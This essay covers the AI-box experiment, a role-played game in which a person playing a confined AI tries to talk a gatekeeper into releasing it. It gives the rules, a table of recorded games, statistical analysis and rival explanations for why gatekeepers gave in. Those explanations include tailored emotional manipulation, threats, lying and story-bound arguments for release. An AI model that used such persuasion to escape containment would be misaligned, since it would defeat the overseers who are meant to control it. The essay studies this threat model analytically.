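# The AI-box experiment and what role-played demonstrations can show about AI persuasion

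## The claim in dispute and the rules of the game

The AI-box experiment is a two-player game about whether anyone could keep a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) confined. One player plays the AI, whose only contact with the world is a text conversation. The other plays a person who can let the AI out but has resolved not to. They talk in a private text chat, and the AI player wins only if the other player decides to let the AI out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), devised the game and played the AI in the first two rounds, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Both let him out, and neither conversation has become public.

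A box is any arrangement that lets an AI affect the world only through a narrow channel, which in this game is a text conversation. The AI party is the human who plays the AI. The gatekeeper is the person, in the game or in life, who can release the AI and has resolved not to. Release means the gatekeeper's knowing and voluntary decision to let the AI out. According to *AI Boxing*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, anyone who builds a box has to stop the AI both from reaching the world directly and from persuading its human contact to free it. Yudkowsky's game tests only whether the AI party can persuade the gatekeeper.

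### The dispute

For years before anyone role-played the question, people disagreed about whether a superhuman AI could be safely kept in a box. By 1993 the engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, held that people could confine such machines, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took the opposite view in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought confinement was inherently impractical, and asked readers to imagine being locked at home with limited communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time, though he left open how. His argument rests mainly on the difference in speed, since two hours of the masters' time would give the prisoner about 228 years to plan.

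In a mailing list debate in October 2000, James Rogers argued that an AI is bound by the same physics and mathematics as everyone else, so its makers could strictly limit its resources until they had better safeguards and still find it very useful. Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, replied that an AI markedly smarter than its keepers could simply convince them to let it out, especially if its arguments reached a wider public. Dan Fabulich found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy imprisoning such an AI permanently while it begged for nothing more than a monitored web browser. He did not think cutting off all communication would solve the problem either, because an AI that can't communicate with anyone is useless, and he compared it to a giant space heater. A useful boxed AI therefore needs a channel to a person.

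By the summer of 2002 the argument was familiar enough that Yudkowsky (2002) wrote it as a dialogue between two unnamed speakers in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list. The first speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman AI, meaning one well beyond human ability, would make its keepers want to let it out. The first doesn't see how, since a person can always say no. The second then suggests a test in which the first can resolve beforehand, as firmly as he likes, not to let the AI out, and receives $10 if he holds out.

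Yudkowsky wrote both parts of the script, and a real defender of boxes might have argued the proposer's side better. Rogers, for example, wanted constraints as a stopgap and did not rely on anyone's strength of will. But Yudkowsky says he kept meeting people who held the view in the script. In a reply to a critic on the list on 7 July 2002, he described people who planned to build an AI and hold it until it had convinced them that it was "Friendly", his word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. This plan has a weakness even if nobody is gullible, because it ends in release and much of the evidence for release comes through the channel the AI uses to speak. A keeper following the plan has to agree to release the AI at the right moment and not before. The gatekeeper in the game has an easier task, at least in theory, because refusing every request is enough to win.

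In a message on the same day, Colin Hales objected that the whole scenario was incoherent. He argued that a mind learns to understand people by being in the world with them, much as nobody learns the piano by correspondence without a keyboard, ears or fingers. An AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would therefore already have been outside. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but pointed out that others would then propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or would train the AI on the outside world first and lock it up afterwards. Present-day language models fit the last of these proposals, since they learned to converse from enormous quantities of human writing and their developers can then put them in an isolated environment.

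### Two claims that can both be true

Yudkowsky based the rules for the AI party on the claim that a transhuman mind can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He based the gatekeeper's rules on a person's statement that they cannot imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade them once they have made up their mind.

The two statements are compatible because the claim about the terminal concerns what a transhuman mind could do, while the gatekeeper's statement concerns what one person can picture. A chess beginner loses to a grandmaster through moves he could not have imagined. The proposer in the script goes wrong by treating the failure to imagine a persuasive conversation as a reason to believe that there is none. Yudkowsky designed the game to challenge that inference. If an ordinary human playing the AI can find persuasive words that the gatekeeper could not imagine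 beforehand, then the gatekeeper's imagination was a poor guide to what a conversation can do. Yudkowsky's posted policy was therefore to play only people who actually advocated a box for transhuman AI and who said that they could not imagine how one would persuade them.

### The rules, and what each is for

Yudkowsky wrote most of the rules after the two games that made the experiment known, as a protocol to guide later players. The gatekeepers in those games, Russell and McFadzean, played under only two conditions, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky reports that he voluntarily followed the AI party's half of the protocol in both games, and that he wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's half earlier. Anyone who reads the first two results in light of the full protocol is therefore relying on his word for the AI party's conduct, and cannot assume that the gatekeepers felt bound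 by anything beyond the original two conditions.

The minimum time matters because a person who refuses to listen does not find out whether listening is dangerous. The gatekeeper must really talk to the AI party for the agreed time. Turning to classical music for two hours breaks the rules, and so does a standing threat to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom. The minimum applies only to the gatekeeper. On 8 July 2002 Yudkowsky explained to Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, that the AI party may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen, and that McFadzean had held out for about four hours. Presumably McFadzean could have left halfway through with the money, so keeping him in the conversation itself took persuasion.

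The handicap is the sum the AI party pays if the gatekeeper does not release the AI. It was $10 against Russell and $20 against McFadzean, which gave each gatekeeper a small reason to refuse. Yudkowsky ruled out every other real-world stake for the players, including money and status. The AI may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but the person playing it may not promise $100 after the game, get a friend to promise it, or send thugs to the gatekeeper's house. Such tricks might well work, but they would only demonstrate the power of bribery and force, which nobody in the dispute had doubted.

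The gatekeeper must deliberately decide to release the AI. If the AI party tricks the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to another question, the AI stays in. It also stays in if the gatekeeper makes a mistake that would free a real AI, such as accepting a complicated blueprint for a nanoscale manufacturing device, or granting "input-only" internet access that still lets the AI send requests to outside servers. Fabulich's web browser would not have counted as a win. In this respect Yudkowsky set the AI party a harder task than a real AI would face, because the claim in dispute was about changing a person's mind, and a gatekeeper's carelessness is not evidence for it. He also suggested a variant in which such a Trojan horse counts as a win and an outside judge decides whether the gatekeeper has fallen for one.

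The AI party supplies the result of any test in the role-play. Without this rule, a gatekeeper might win by demanding something that a transhuman AI could perhaps produce but a human playing one could not, such as a cure for cancer. If the gatekeeper refuses to discuss release until the AI has cured cancer, the AI party can type, "Here is the cure," and the cure then exists in the story and works. The gatekeeper cannot reply that the laboratory tried it and every patient died. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI party may announce that a week has passed and resume the conversation. But the rules still allow the gatekeeper to accept the cure and refuse to release the AI.

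So the AI party controls the facts of the story, but the gatekeeper still decides how to answer. Under the same rule, the AI party describes how the AI's makers built it and decides what the gatekeeper sees when inspecting its source code, on the assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code or fake the appearance of its own thoughts. This puts some pressure on a gatekeeper who bargains, because once a condition they named is met, they have to find another reason to refuse or refuse without one.

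The gatekeeper may resist with logic, with illogic or by simply refusing to be convinced, and may even drop out of character, as long as the conversation continues until the minimum time is up. The AI party may use any means within the rules, including lying. Even a phone call outside the game to assure the gatekeeper that the AI is honest may be a tactic, and an AI party who needs the gatekeeper's trust in a real emergency can always concede. This freedom on both sides makes a release harder to explain away, because the gatekeeper didn't have to win the argument and could have answered every message with "no".

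Yudkowsky also limited the experiment to one gatekeeper, who has both the physical ability and the recognised right to release the AI. A real AI might do better by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but that would test the security arrangements rather than a determined person's ability to resist persuasion. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but may not consult real ones or make the AI convince a committee. Yudkowsky left committees to future variants. By default, the gatekeeper character knows the AI project intimately and understands the theory behind it at least as well as the person playing the part.

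Michael Wiik, the critic to whom Yudkowsky was replying on 7 July, asked what would happen if the AI party lied, starting with its promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules, and that the AI has not won until the gatekeeper sends a message announcing its release. The AI party could therefore cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent would itself show something. This protects the gatekeeper well but does less for onlookers. Unless both players agree to reveal more, onlookers see only the agreement to play and the size of the handicap, both posted publicly beforehand, and a message with the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted the conversation kept private so that people could not read a transcript and decide that they would never have fallen for it.

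The results impressed Finney, but he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, why they wanted to keep the AI in, and what they thought would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and supply reasons for holding firm, so that everyone could see how strong the gatekeeper's resolve was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time. The gatekeeper's commitment matters because the dispute is about people who have made up their minds, and the only evidence of that in the protocol is the gatekeeper's own statement.

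The rules are not meant to make the contest even. When the futurist Anders Sandberg considered trying the scenario with his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him to report it as role-playing, where both sides ought to have a fair chance. In the experiment, a finding that the AI party had no chance at all would have been a perfectly good result.

### Three questions

Arguments about the game easily shift between three questions: whether a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse can ever be persuaded, how often that happens, and what a superhuman system would achieve in the AI's role. Evidence that settles one question may be barely relevant to the others.

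An existence claim holds that something can happen at least once, so a single genuine case proves it. One such claim is that at least one person who had firmly resolved to keep the AI in has released it after a text conversation. The case must be genuine, and a hundred doubtful cases may prove less than one sound one. Even after a sound case, the next gatekeeper can reply that Russell was persuadable but he himself is not. He may be right, but anyone whose project relies on his reply needs to know how common people like him are, and one case can't show that.

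A frequency claim holds that something happens in a given share of cases, for example that one in twenty people who resolve to keep the AI in will release it within two hours. To support such a claim, one needs to know how the players came to take part and how every game ended, including the failures. Even a low frequency can matter. If twenty such gatekeepers each had an independent one-in-twenty chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would release the AI would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Yudkowsky did not claim a frequency and described his results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

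Anecdotes can still shift a reasonable opinion, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In an invented example, gatekeepers would announce a release in 60% of games if the hypothesis were true and in 20% if it were false, so an announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The 20% figure for a false hypothesis covers every other reason a gatekeeper might announce a release, and the more plausible those reasons are, the weaker the evidence. If an announcement were equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the announcement should not change anyone's opinion.

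The game can offer only indirect evidence about a superhuman system, since a human always plays the AI. If the AI party wins, it is natural to conclude that a more capable persuader could have done at least as well against the same gatekeeper, but a loss does not show that a more capable mind would also have failed.

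## The games on record and their results

Yudkowsky played the AI in five games and won three. Other people have since played under his rules or their own variants, and their write-ups bring the list to sixteen games. A human played the AI in every game, and the gatekeeper released the AI in seven. Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, took part in six of the sixteen, mostly as the AI. The table lists the AI party first in each pairing.

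| Date | AI party v gatekeeper | Rules and outside stakes | Length | Result | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky v Nathan Russell | Secrecy and two-hour minimum; $10 handicap | Not stated | Release | Secret |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky v David McFadzean | Same rules; $20 handicap | About 4 h | Release | Secret |
| Perhaps 2004–05 | Yudkowsky v first paying challenger | Gatekeeper pays for a release; offers up to $5,000 | Not stated | Release | Secret |
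| Same period | Yudkowsky v second paying challenger | Same | Not stated | No release | Secret |
| Same period | Yudkowsky v third paying challenger | Same | Not stated | No release | Secret |
| By January 2013 | Tuxedage v a first gatekeeper | Yudkowsky's rules; stakes not stated | Not stated | No release | Secret |
| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider v Tuxedage | Yudkowsky's rules; stakes not stated | Not stated | No release | Secret |
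| By September 2013 | Tuxedage v SoundLogic | Tuxedage's rules; $20 to play, $40 more for a release | Not stated | Release | Secret, but a third party read it |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage v Alexei | Tuxedage's rules, except that the gatekeeper sets the facts; $300 to play, or $750 in all for a release | 2 h 30 min, 13,000 words | No release | Secret |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage v an anonymous gatekeeper | Tuxedage's rules; same stakes | 5 h, 17,000 words | No release | Secret, but Alexei read it |
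| Late 2013 | Tuxedage v another anonymous gatekeeper | Not stated | Not stated | Release | Secret |
| By mid-2014 | Khoth v a gatekeeper | Not stated | Not stated | No release | Public |
| Spring 2015 | pinkgothic v Tarwedge | Tuxedage's rules; no money | 2 h 32 min | Release | Public, partly from memory |
| 2013 or later | A LessWrong user v an anonymous gatekeeper | Yudkowsky's rules; stakes not stated | 2 h 20 min | No release | Secret |
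| By 2024 | Another LessWrong user v DaemonicSigil | Gatekeeper must read and answer everything; no money | AI party conceded | No release | Excerpts |
| 2024 | Ra v datawitch | Yudkowsky's rules; no money | About 4 h | Release | Secret |

### Yudkowsky's five games

The primary evidence for the 2002 results is a message from each gatekeeper to SL4, the mailing list that hosted the debate. RationalWiki, which is mostly unfriendly to Yudkowsky, dates Russell's message to 8 March and McFadzean's to 5 July in its entry *AI-box experiment*. Yudkowsky's page about the experiment lists only these two games, so someone who reads only that page sees two wins in two games.

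Yudkowsky disclosed the other three games later, in an essay that the RationalWiki entry quotes. People had started offering him thousands of dollars, $5,000 in his example, if he could persuade them to release the AI. *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page, dates these offers to 2004 or 2005, but the page is unsigned and is weak evidence for the date. Yudkowsky checked that the challengers could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

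In 2002, a gatekeeper who released the AI gave up only the handicap. The later gatekeepers had to pay out of their own pockets, and $5,000 is 250 times what McFadzean gave up. The later challengers also seemed merely curious to Yudkowsky, whose policy required convinced defenders of boxes. According to the RationalWiki entry, Russell Wallace, one of the two who held out, wrote afterwards that he had treated release as a serious question throughout and had never been close to agreeing to it.

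These five games can't show whether playing for real money makes a gatekeeper less likely to let the AI out, because the stakes and the kind of gatekeeper changed at the same time. The drop from two wins out of two to one out of three may also be chance. If three wins fell at random among five games, the first two games would both be wins 30% of the time.

### Tuxedage's six games

Tuxedage kept a running tally that seems inconsistent. It lists one loss, then two wins, two losses and two more wins, which makes four wins and three losses, but it gives the total as three wins and three losses.

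Going through the individual games resolves most of the difficulty. Tuxedage lost the first game as the AI and reported it in January 2013. That September, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* announced two wins, but only the one against SoundLogic was as the AI. In the other, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper and kept Fjoelsvider in the box. Tuxedage lost two more games as the AI later that month, then reported another win as the AI, against an anonymous gatekeeper, and correctly put the overall record at three wins and three losses. The extra win in the tally is probably either a mistake or a count of wins as the AI, of which there were two by then.

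However, Tuxedage's total combines results from both roles, AI and gatekeeper. Tuxedage beat Fjoelsvider as the gatekeeper, which means the AI party failed to get out in that game. As the AI, Tuxedage won two games out of five.

The games were played under different rules. Tuxedage objected that Yudkowsky's protocol let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook during the game. He banned both before playing SoundLogic, which made the AI party's task easier because the gatekeeper could no longer hold out by ignoring the messages. SoundLogic released the AI, but on reflection no longer stood by the decision. A third party who read the log confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

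Alexei, the next gatekeeper, wanted the rules changed in the gatekeeper's favor. He feared that an AI party who controls the facts of the story could announce an algorithm that compels the gatekeeper to open the box, so the players gave the gatekeeper control of the facts. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it stayed confined, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody dies. He also had to leave when the agreed two and a half hours ended, so Tuxedage could not continue into overtime. Alexei kept the AI in, but said he had come close to losing a couple of times and would have lost under the original rules.

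The next gatekeeper, who was anonymous, held out for five hours. They had studied Tuxedage's earlier write-ups, guessed some of the methods from them, and thought there was a large chance they would have given in without that preparation. Since gatekeepers can learn from reports of earlier games, these games are not independent trials.

Before the two September losses, the players estimated the AI party's chance of winning. Alexei put it at 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper at less than 1%. Tuxedage's estimates were 90% and 85%, although the first came before the change of rules. If both of Tuxedage's estimates had been accurate and the games independent, the chance of losing both would have been 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15). The gatekeepers seem to have forecast these games better, but equally confident gatekeepers have lost other games.

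### Other players

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a game in which the gatekeeper, Tarwedge, put the chance of releasing the AI at 0%. His opponent, pinkgothic, was an experienced player of text role-playing games and expected to lose. No money was at stake, and the two had role-played together for years. Tarwedge released the AI after 2 hours and 32 minutes.

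The release came two minutes after the agreed deadline. At the start, the players had settled on two and a half hours, and pinkgothic had written that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. By a literal reading of the agreement, Tarwedge had already won when he released the AI, but he had not looked at the clock. Yudkowsky's protocol allows overtime, so the release counts under its rules. Alexandra Surdina, a colleague of pinkgothic's who reviewed the session, accepted it as a win for the AI. Her reservation was that the backstory described the AI's makers as competent, which may have encouraged Tarwedge to trust their work.

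This is the only release in the table with a public log, and part of that log is reconstructed. pinkgothic forgot to record the session and Tarwedge's computer restarted in the middle of it, so they rewrote the missing part from memory soon afterwards.

The most recent release in the table came in a game between two people who live together. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch describes being certain of beating Ra, then conceding after about four hours. They played in separate rooms and exchanged only text. They dropped the handicap because $20 meant nothing to datawitch, a well-off software engineer. They did not announce the game publicly beforehand, but datawitch told a few friends and agreed with Ra to write about the result.

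Only three of the seven releases, McFadzean's, Tarwedge's and datawitch's, have a recorded game length. All three came after the agreed time had run out, when the gatekeeper could have stopped and won. Getting the gatekeeper to stay therefore seems to be a large part of what a successful AI party does, although the anonymous gatekeeper who stayed for five hours did not release the AI. A strict two-hour limit might have produced rather different results.

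AI parties have written up losses too. One lost in 2 hours and 20 minutes to a gatekeeper who met every proposal with delays, invented regulations and requests for clarification. By the end, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had nanobots of its own design in the atmosphere. A real AI with all that would have little further need of the gatekeeper, but the game counted as a loss because the gatekeeper never deliberately released it. Another AI party bluffed, threatening to make the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, read the most disgusting text on the internet. DaemonicSigil acknowledged the message and carried on, and the AI party eventually conceded.

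Khoth's game shows how a loss can later be reported as a win. In the comments on pinkgothic's account, a reader linked to Khoth's log as an earlier public example and said the approach had apparently won once. The player behind it replied that it hadn't.

### A series on hearsay

Justin Corwin reportedly played the largest set of games and described it on SL4, but the accounts of it are second-hand. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread Byzantine Laser started on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, another poster mentioned a sequel by "some other guy", who had also succeeded, and linked to an SL4 message. Under Tuxedage's post about the two wins, a commenter recalled a series in which one person had played several kinds of AI, some honest and some not very bright, against people who were probably from outside the LessWrong community. As the commenter remembered it, everyone let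 the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought artificial intelligence was immoral and eventually refused to discuss it. Another commenter suggested the same SL4 message as the source.

The first commenter described this memory as extremely fallible, so it can't support a number. Neither account includes the number of games, a gatekeeper's name or a quotation from a log, so the table leaves the series out. The omission could matter a great deal, because the series, in which nearly everyone reportedly gave in, might include more games than all of Yudkowsky's, and its gatekeepers would have been closer to the general public than most of the people in the table.

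### The small-sample arithmetic

Some people treat the record as a success rate. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says that Yudkowsky can talk himself out of a box 50% of the time. He got out in three of his five games, or 60%, but five games can hardly distinguish a 50% success rate from one of 60% or 20%.

Three of Yudkowsky's five games ended in release. If each game has the same unknown chance p of ending that way, the exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 15% to about 95%. The results are therefore compatible with an AI party who usually fails and with one who almost always succeeds. At the lower end of the interval, three or more releases in five games would happen only 2.5% of the time, so p solves 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025. At the upper end, three or fewer releases would happen only 2.5% of the time.

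| Games | Releases | Observed share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| Yudkowsky, larger stakes | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| Yudkowsky, all five | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Tuxedage as the AI | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the results are no evidence that Yudkowsky was a better persuader than Tuxedage. They do rule out a few extreme views. If a release happened in only one game in a hundred, three or more releases in five games would occur about once in 100,000 sets of five. Someone who believes that determined gatekeepers almost never give in needs another explanation for Yudkowsky's results, for example that his gatekeepers were not very determined.

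Even these wide intervals assume that the number of games was fixed in advance, but Yudkowsky stopped because he was losing. Stopping after a loss lowers the observed share of wins, since the last game on record is then always a loss. A player who has an even chance of winning each game, but quits after the first loss, will show a winning share of only 31% on average. Yudkowsky's stopping rule was looser, and nobody knows what he would have done after a third win, so there is no simple correction.

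### Why adding the games together doesn't help

Pooling all sixteen games gives seven releases, or 44%, with an interval of about 20% to 70%. This calculation assumes that every game had the same chance of release. That is implausible for Alexei's game, in which the gatekeeper could rewrite the world, and SoundLogic's, in which the AI party could.

The players also chose each other. Yudkowsky first looked for people who firmly believed in boxing an AI, and later accepted people who could afford to lose money. Tuxedage had more invitations than time and took the highest bidders, which favours gatekeepers who are rich, curious or very sure of themselves. After the two losses, Tuxedage raised the price to $3,000 a game, plus another $3,000 for a win. Tuxedage also had a policy of not playing friends, partly because an AI party who knows the gatekeeper can tailor the arguments. Tarwedge and datawitch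 both played people who knew them well, and both lost. Two games prove little, but friendship between the players is another condition that varies from game to game.

The recorded games may lean towards gatekeepers who are easier to persuade, because AI parties may avoid the others. In the comments on datawitch's account, one reader offered to bet at least $10,000 against an AI party's $1,000 that he would not let the AI out. He predicted that nobody would accept, although an AI party with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning would make money on average.

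Games that the gatekeeper wins may be reported less often, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has done what everyone expected and has little to write about. Under the same post, one reader mentioned an unreported win as the gatekeeper and wondered about publication bias. Another described an easy win as the gatekeeper against a friend in about 2015. Adding these two games to the table would lower the share of releases from 44% to 39%, and they came to light only because datawitch had published a loss. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that a great many games had taken place and that wins by the AI were clearly the exception, naming only two winners, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, and linking to one more.

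Selective reporting can greatly distort the apparent share of games that end in release. For example, if gatekeepers released the AI in 10% of all games, and players wrote up 80% of the releases but only 20% of the refusals, readers would hear about 8 releases and 18 refusals from every 100 games. The apparent release rate would be 31%, about three times the true one. Nobody knows the real reporting rates for the AI-box game, so nobody can calculate the share among all games played from the 44% figure.

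The bias may not always run this way, because AI parties who lose after weeks of preparation may also want to publish their accounts. Several of the losses in the table became public for that reason. Unreported refusals, however many there are, weaken claims about how often gatekeepers release the AI, but not the claim that a gatekeeper can be persuaded at all. That claim depends on whether at least one of the seven gatekeepers had really resolved to refuse and really changed their mind.

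## Rival explanations for why gatekeepers gave in

Players and onlookers have proposed at least seven explanations of why gatekeepers released the AI. Several can be true of the same game, since an argument may work better on a gatekeeper who is curious or absorbed in the story. But they imply different things about who gives in and how those people later see their decision.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
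|---|---|
| A sound argument inside the story | It works on many kinds of gatekeeper, and they still endorse it afterwards |
| Emotional pressure fitted to the individual | Knowing the gatekeeper helps, generic scripts fail, and gatekeepers later disown the decision |
| Immersion | Gatekeepers who play the part honestly give in, and those who step out of the story hold firm |
| An appeal outside the story | Gatekeepers who release the AI already worry about AI, and immersion is unnecessary |
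| Curiosity, or indifference to a small sum | Releases become rare once the gatekeeper has real money to lose |
| Loyalty within a small community | Friends and admirers give in, and strangers refuse |
| Collusion or fabrication | The AI party has no working method and avoids opponents who might expose that |

### An argument inside the story

Yudkowsky has revealed almost nothing about his method. He said there was "no super-clever special trick" and that he "just did it the hard way", without bribing anyone. If his account is true, it rules out a gimmick but leaves most other explanations open.

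Ron Garret, who played the AI for two hours and lost, gives the nearest thing to a second-hand account of how Yudkowsky won. *Reflections on being an AI in a box* (Garret, 2008) describes his own game, which is missing from the table of outcomes above and would lower the pooled share of releases from 44% to 41%. In a comment some years later, after talking to Yudkowsky, Garret wrote that he now understood how Yudkowsky had won his games. He believed that Yudkowsky had used a straightforward argument to convince the gatekeeper that letting the AI out would be good, though Yudkowsky didn't believe this himself. Garret inferred this and doesn't report that Yudkowsky confirmed it.

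The RationalWiki entry *AI-box experiment* objects that anyone with a correct argument for release should have won every game. The objection would be good if the argument had to hold in all circumstances, but the AI party invents the circumstances. The entry itself lists the argument that somebody else will eventually build an AI, perhaps without a box, so the gatekeeper should release this one to prevent the damage. If the AI party has already established that its makers were careful and that a reckless rival is a month from finishing, the conclusion may well follow. Such an argument can be sound within the story but useless outside it, because a real gatekeeper cannot take those facts on trust.

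Alexei's game fits this explanation. He told Tuxedage that while preparing he realised he might feel compelled to release an AI whose makers, in its backstory, had taken extraordinary care over safety. He therefore wanted control of the facts, and he kept the AI in the box with that control.

There is less support for the prediction that gatekeepers will go on endorsing the argument. When readers asked whether the release had been a momentary lapse, SoundLogic answered that it had lasted quite a while, and compared it to being put into a "let the AI out of the box phase". That sounds more like a passing state of mind than a conclusion. The gatekeeper who released the AI in Yudkowsky's third game wrote later that they still favoured boxing where it makes sense. Releasing an AI in a story is consistent with supporting boxes in real life, but this gatekeeper had evidently not encountered a general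 argument that boxes are useless.

An argument can also persuade without being sound. A commenter on Tuxedage's report of the SoundLogic game pointed out that keeping the AI in and letting it out each have endless possible consequences, and that the AI party chooses which ones to mention. It will dwell on the harms of confinement and the benefits of release, so a gatekeeper who carefully assigns each a probability and adds them up gets a total biased toward release. If this is right, people who pride themselves on following arguments may be easier to persuade than others.

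### Pressure fitted to the person

Tuxedage's own explanation is manipulation, meaning persuasion that bypasses or misleads a person's reasoning. Tuxedage doubted that any easy, universal trigger exists, but thought that many people have a difficult, individual one, which the AI party has to find. Tuxedage advised gatekeepers to resist all sympathy for the AI and never to play against a friend, because a friend knows too much about them.

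Gatekeepers who won against Tuxedage describe something similar. The first, whose game Tuxedage reported in January 2013, had expected a battle of wits for bragging rights and found the experience emotionally wrecking. This gatekeeper already knew of the weakness that Tuxedage attacked, but had never thought it would matter. The anonymous gatekeeper who held out for five hours had planned to steer the conversation towards subjects they didn't take seriously. They told Tuxedage that this worked until a move that broke no rules and contained no real threat forced them to become personally invested.

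Two games also suggest that pressure fails when it doesn't suit the gatekeeper. Tuxedage blamed the loss to Alexei partly on misreading his personality, despite having dealt with him before. In the other game, the threat of disgusting text failed against DaemonicSigil. *Gatekeeper Victory* describes it as a prepared message posing as a program that would stop only when given an exact phrase releasing the AI. In *AI box experiment are people still interested*, a LessWrong user had said the plan should beat most gatekeepers and would work even on its inventor, who knew how it worked. The inventor had assumed that other people would react the same way.

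This testimony should be discounted somewhat. Tuxedage's later gatekeepers had each paid $300 for a memorable experience, and Tuxedage suggested they might have been impressed because they had paid. Distress alone can't be enough to produce a release, since the gatekeepers who described it most vividly refused to release the AI.

It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky won this way. His remark about disliking the person he turned into refers to the time when he started to lose. If he turned to harsher methods then, he used them in his two losses and may not have used them in his wins.

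### Playing the part honestly

Garret thought of the game as improvised drama. He argued that the AI party can't force the gatekeeper to do anything, just as a magician can't force an audience to believe in magic, so the gatekeeper has to want to believe. He gave his AI a name, a female persona and a long backstory, and tried to feel its desire to escape.

One of Garret's readers objected that a gatekeeper could play a 3,000-year-old janitor who has decided to die and has no interest in freeing anyone. Nobody could persuade that character, the reader argued, so the game works only if the gatekeeper agrees to play somebody persuadable. Garret replied that gatekeepers are supposed to play themselves and need only pretend that the other player is an AI. Even so, a person who sincerely asks "what would I do if all this were true?" may decide to let the AI out while knowing that nothing is at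 risk.

The 2015 game between pinkgothic and Tarwedge is the best place to look for this because its log is public. pinkgothic, who played the AI, sat in a closet to feel more confined. For two hours Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, led the conversation. He treated the AI as an early prototype, quizzed it about ethics and refused to discuss his own views. He planned to hold out until time ran out, and briefly considered trying to convince the AI to stay in the box.

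The conversation changed when Tarwedge began to discuss releasing the AI. The AI argued that isolating a thinking being is cruel and would wear down its ability to work. It then realised, in character, that its keepers could deal with this by restoring it from a backup, and that they might already have done so many times without its knowledge. It begged to be told that this was its first run. By pinkgothic's account, Tarwedge felt that he had either run out of arguments for keeping the AI in or could no longer return to them. He asked a few more questions and let it out. Afterwards he said that he had made a mistake by discussing release at all.

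At least three factors may help explain why Tarwedge gave in. The AI made a moral argument, although a gatekeeper worried about a dangerous AI could have accepted every step of it and still refused. The AI also made an emotional appeal, but it was fairly general. pinkgothic had prepared personal information about Tarwedge for an emergency but never used it, and thought it would have backfired. Immersion seems to have mattered most. pinkgothic believed that actively playing the gatekeeper made it hard for Tarwedge to step out of the role, and stepping out would have been the easiest defence.

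After losing the game, Tarwedge raised his estimate of the chance that a real AI confined to answering questions would get past him from 25% to 90%. His estimate for the average person rose from 80% to 100%. But he also raised his estimate that anyone would build a general AI this century, from 30% to 50%, though the game had given him no information about that. His mood after losing probably explains part of the change in his estimates. Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, who both won, did not change their estimates of whether general AI would be built this century.

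Readers reacted much as Yudkowsky had expected people to react to a transcript. One wrote that, if worried about an unfriendly AI, they would never do what Tarwedge did, but that somebody would release any AI that people accepted as sentient and that didn't seem obviously evil. Another thought a sentient AI was more likely to be dangerous than one without feelings, which would make the AI's suffering a reason to keep it in the box. A third accepted this result as real, though not those of the secret games, and was still baffled by it. Others found the log persuasive, including one who had thought it unlikely that a sane person of average intelligence would release an AI and now thought it very likely. These readers had read the log at leisure, whereas Tarwedge made his decision two and a half hours into a live conversation.

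Immersion alone doesn't make a gatekeeper release the AI. Russell Wallace, who beat Yudkowsky, also took the question seriously. In *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper stayed within the story while stalling with invented regulations. Stepping out of the story does seem to help the gatekeeper, though. The anonymous gatekeeper used deception to disrupt Tuxedage's script, and Tuxedage found that every later attack was weaker once the flow was broken.

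### An appeal outside the story

Perhaps the AI party drops the role and talks to the gatekeeper as one person worried about AI to another. In *AI in a box*, a thread on a philosophy forum, Arepo (2011) describes one such appeal, which a friend had suggested. The AI party argues that a gatekeeper who doesn't want anyone to build a dangerous AI should announce a release, because people will then conclude that even a well-guarded AI is dangerous and will be slower to build one.

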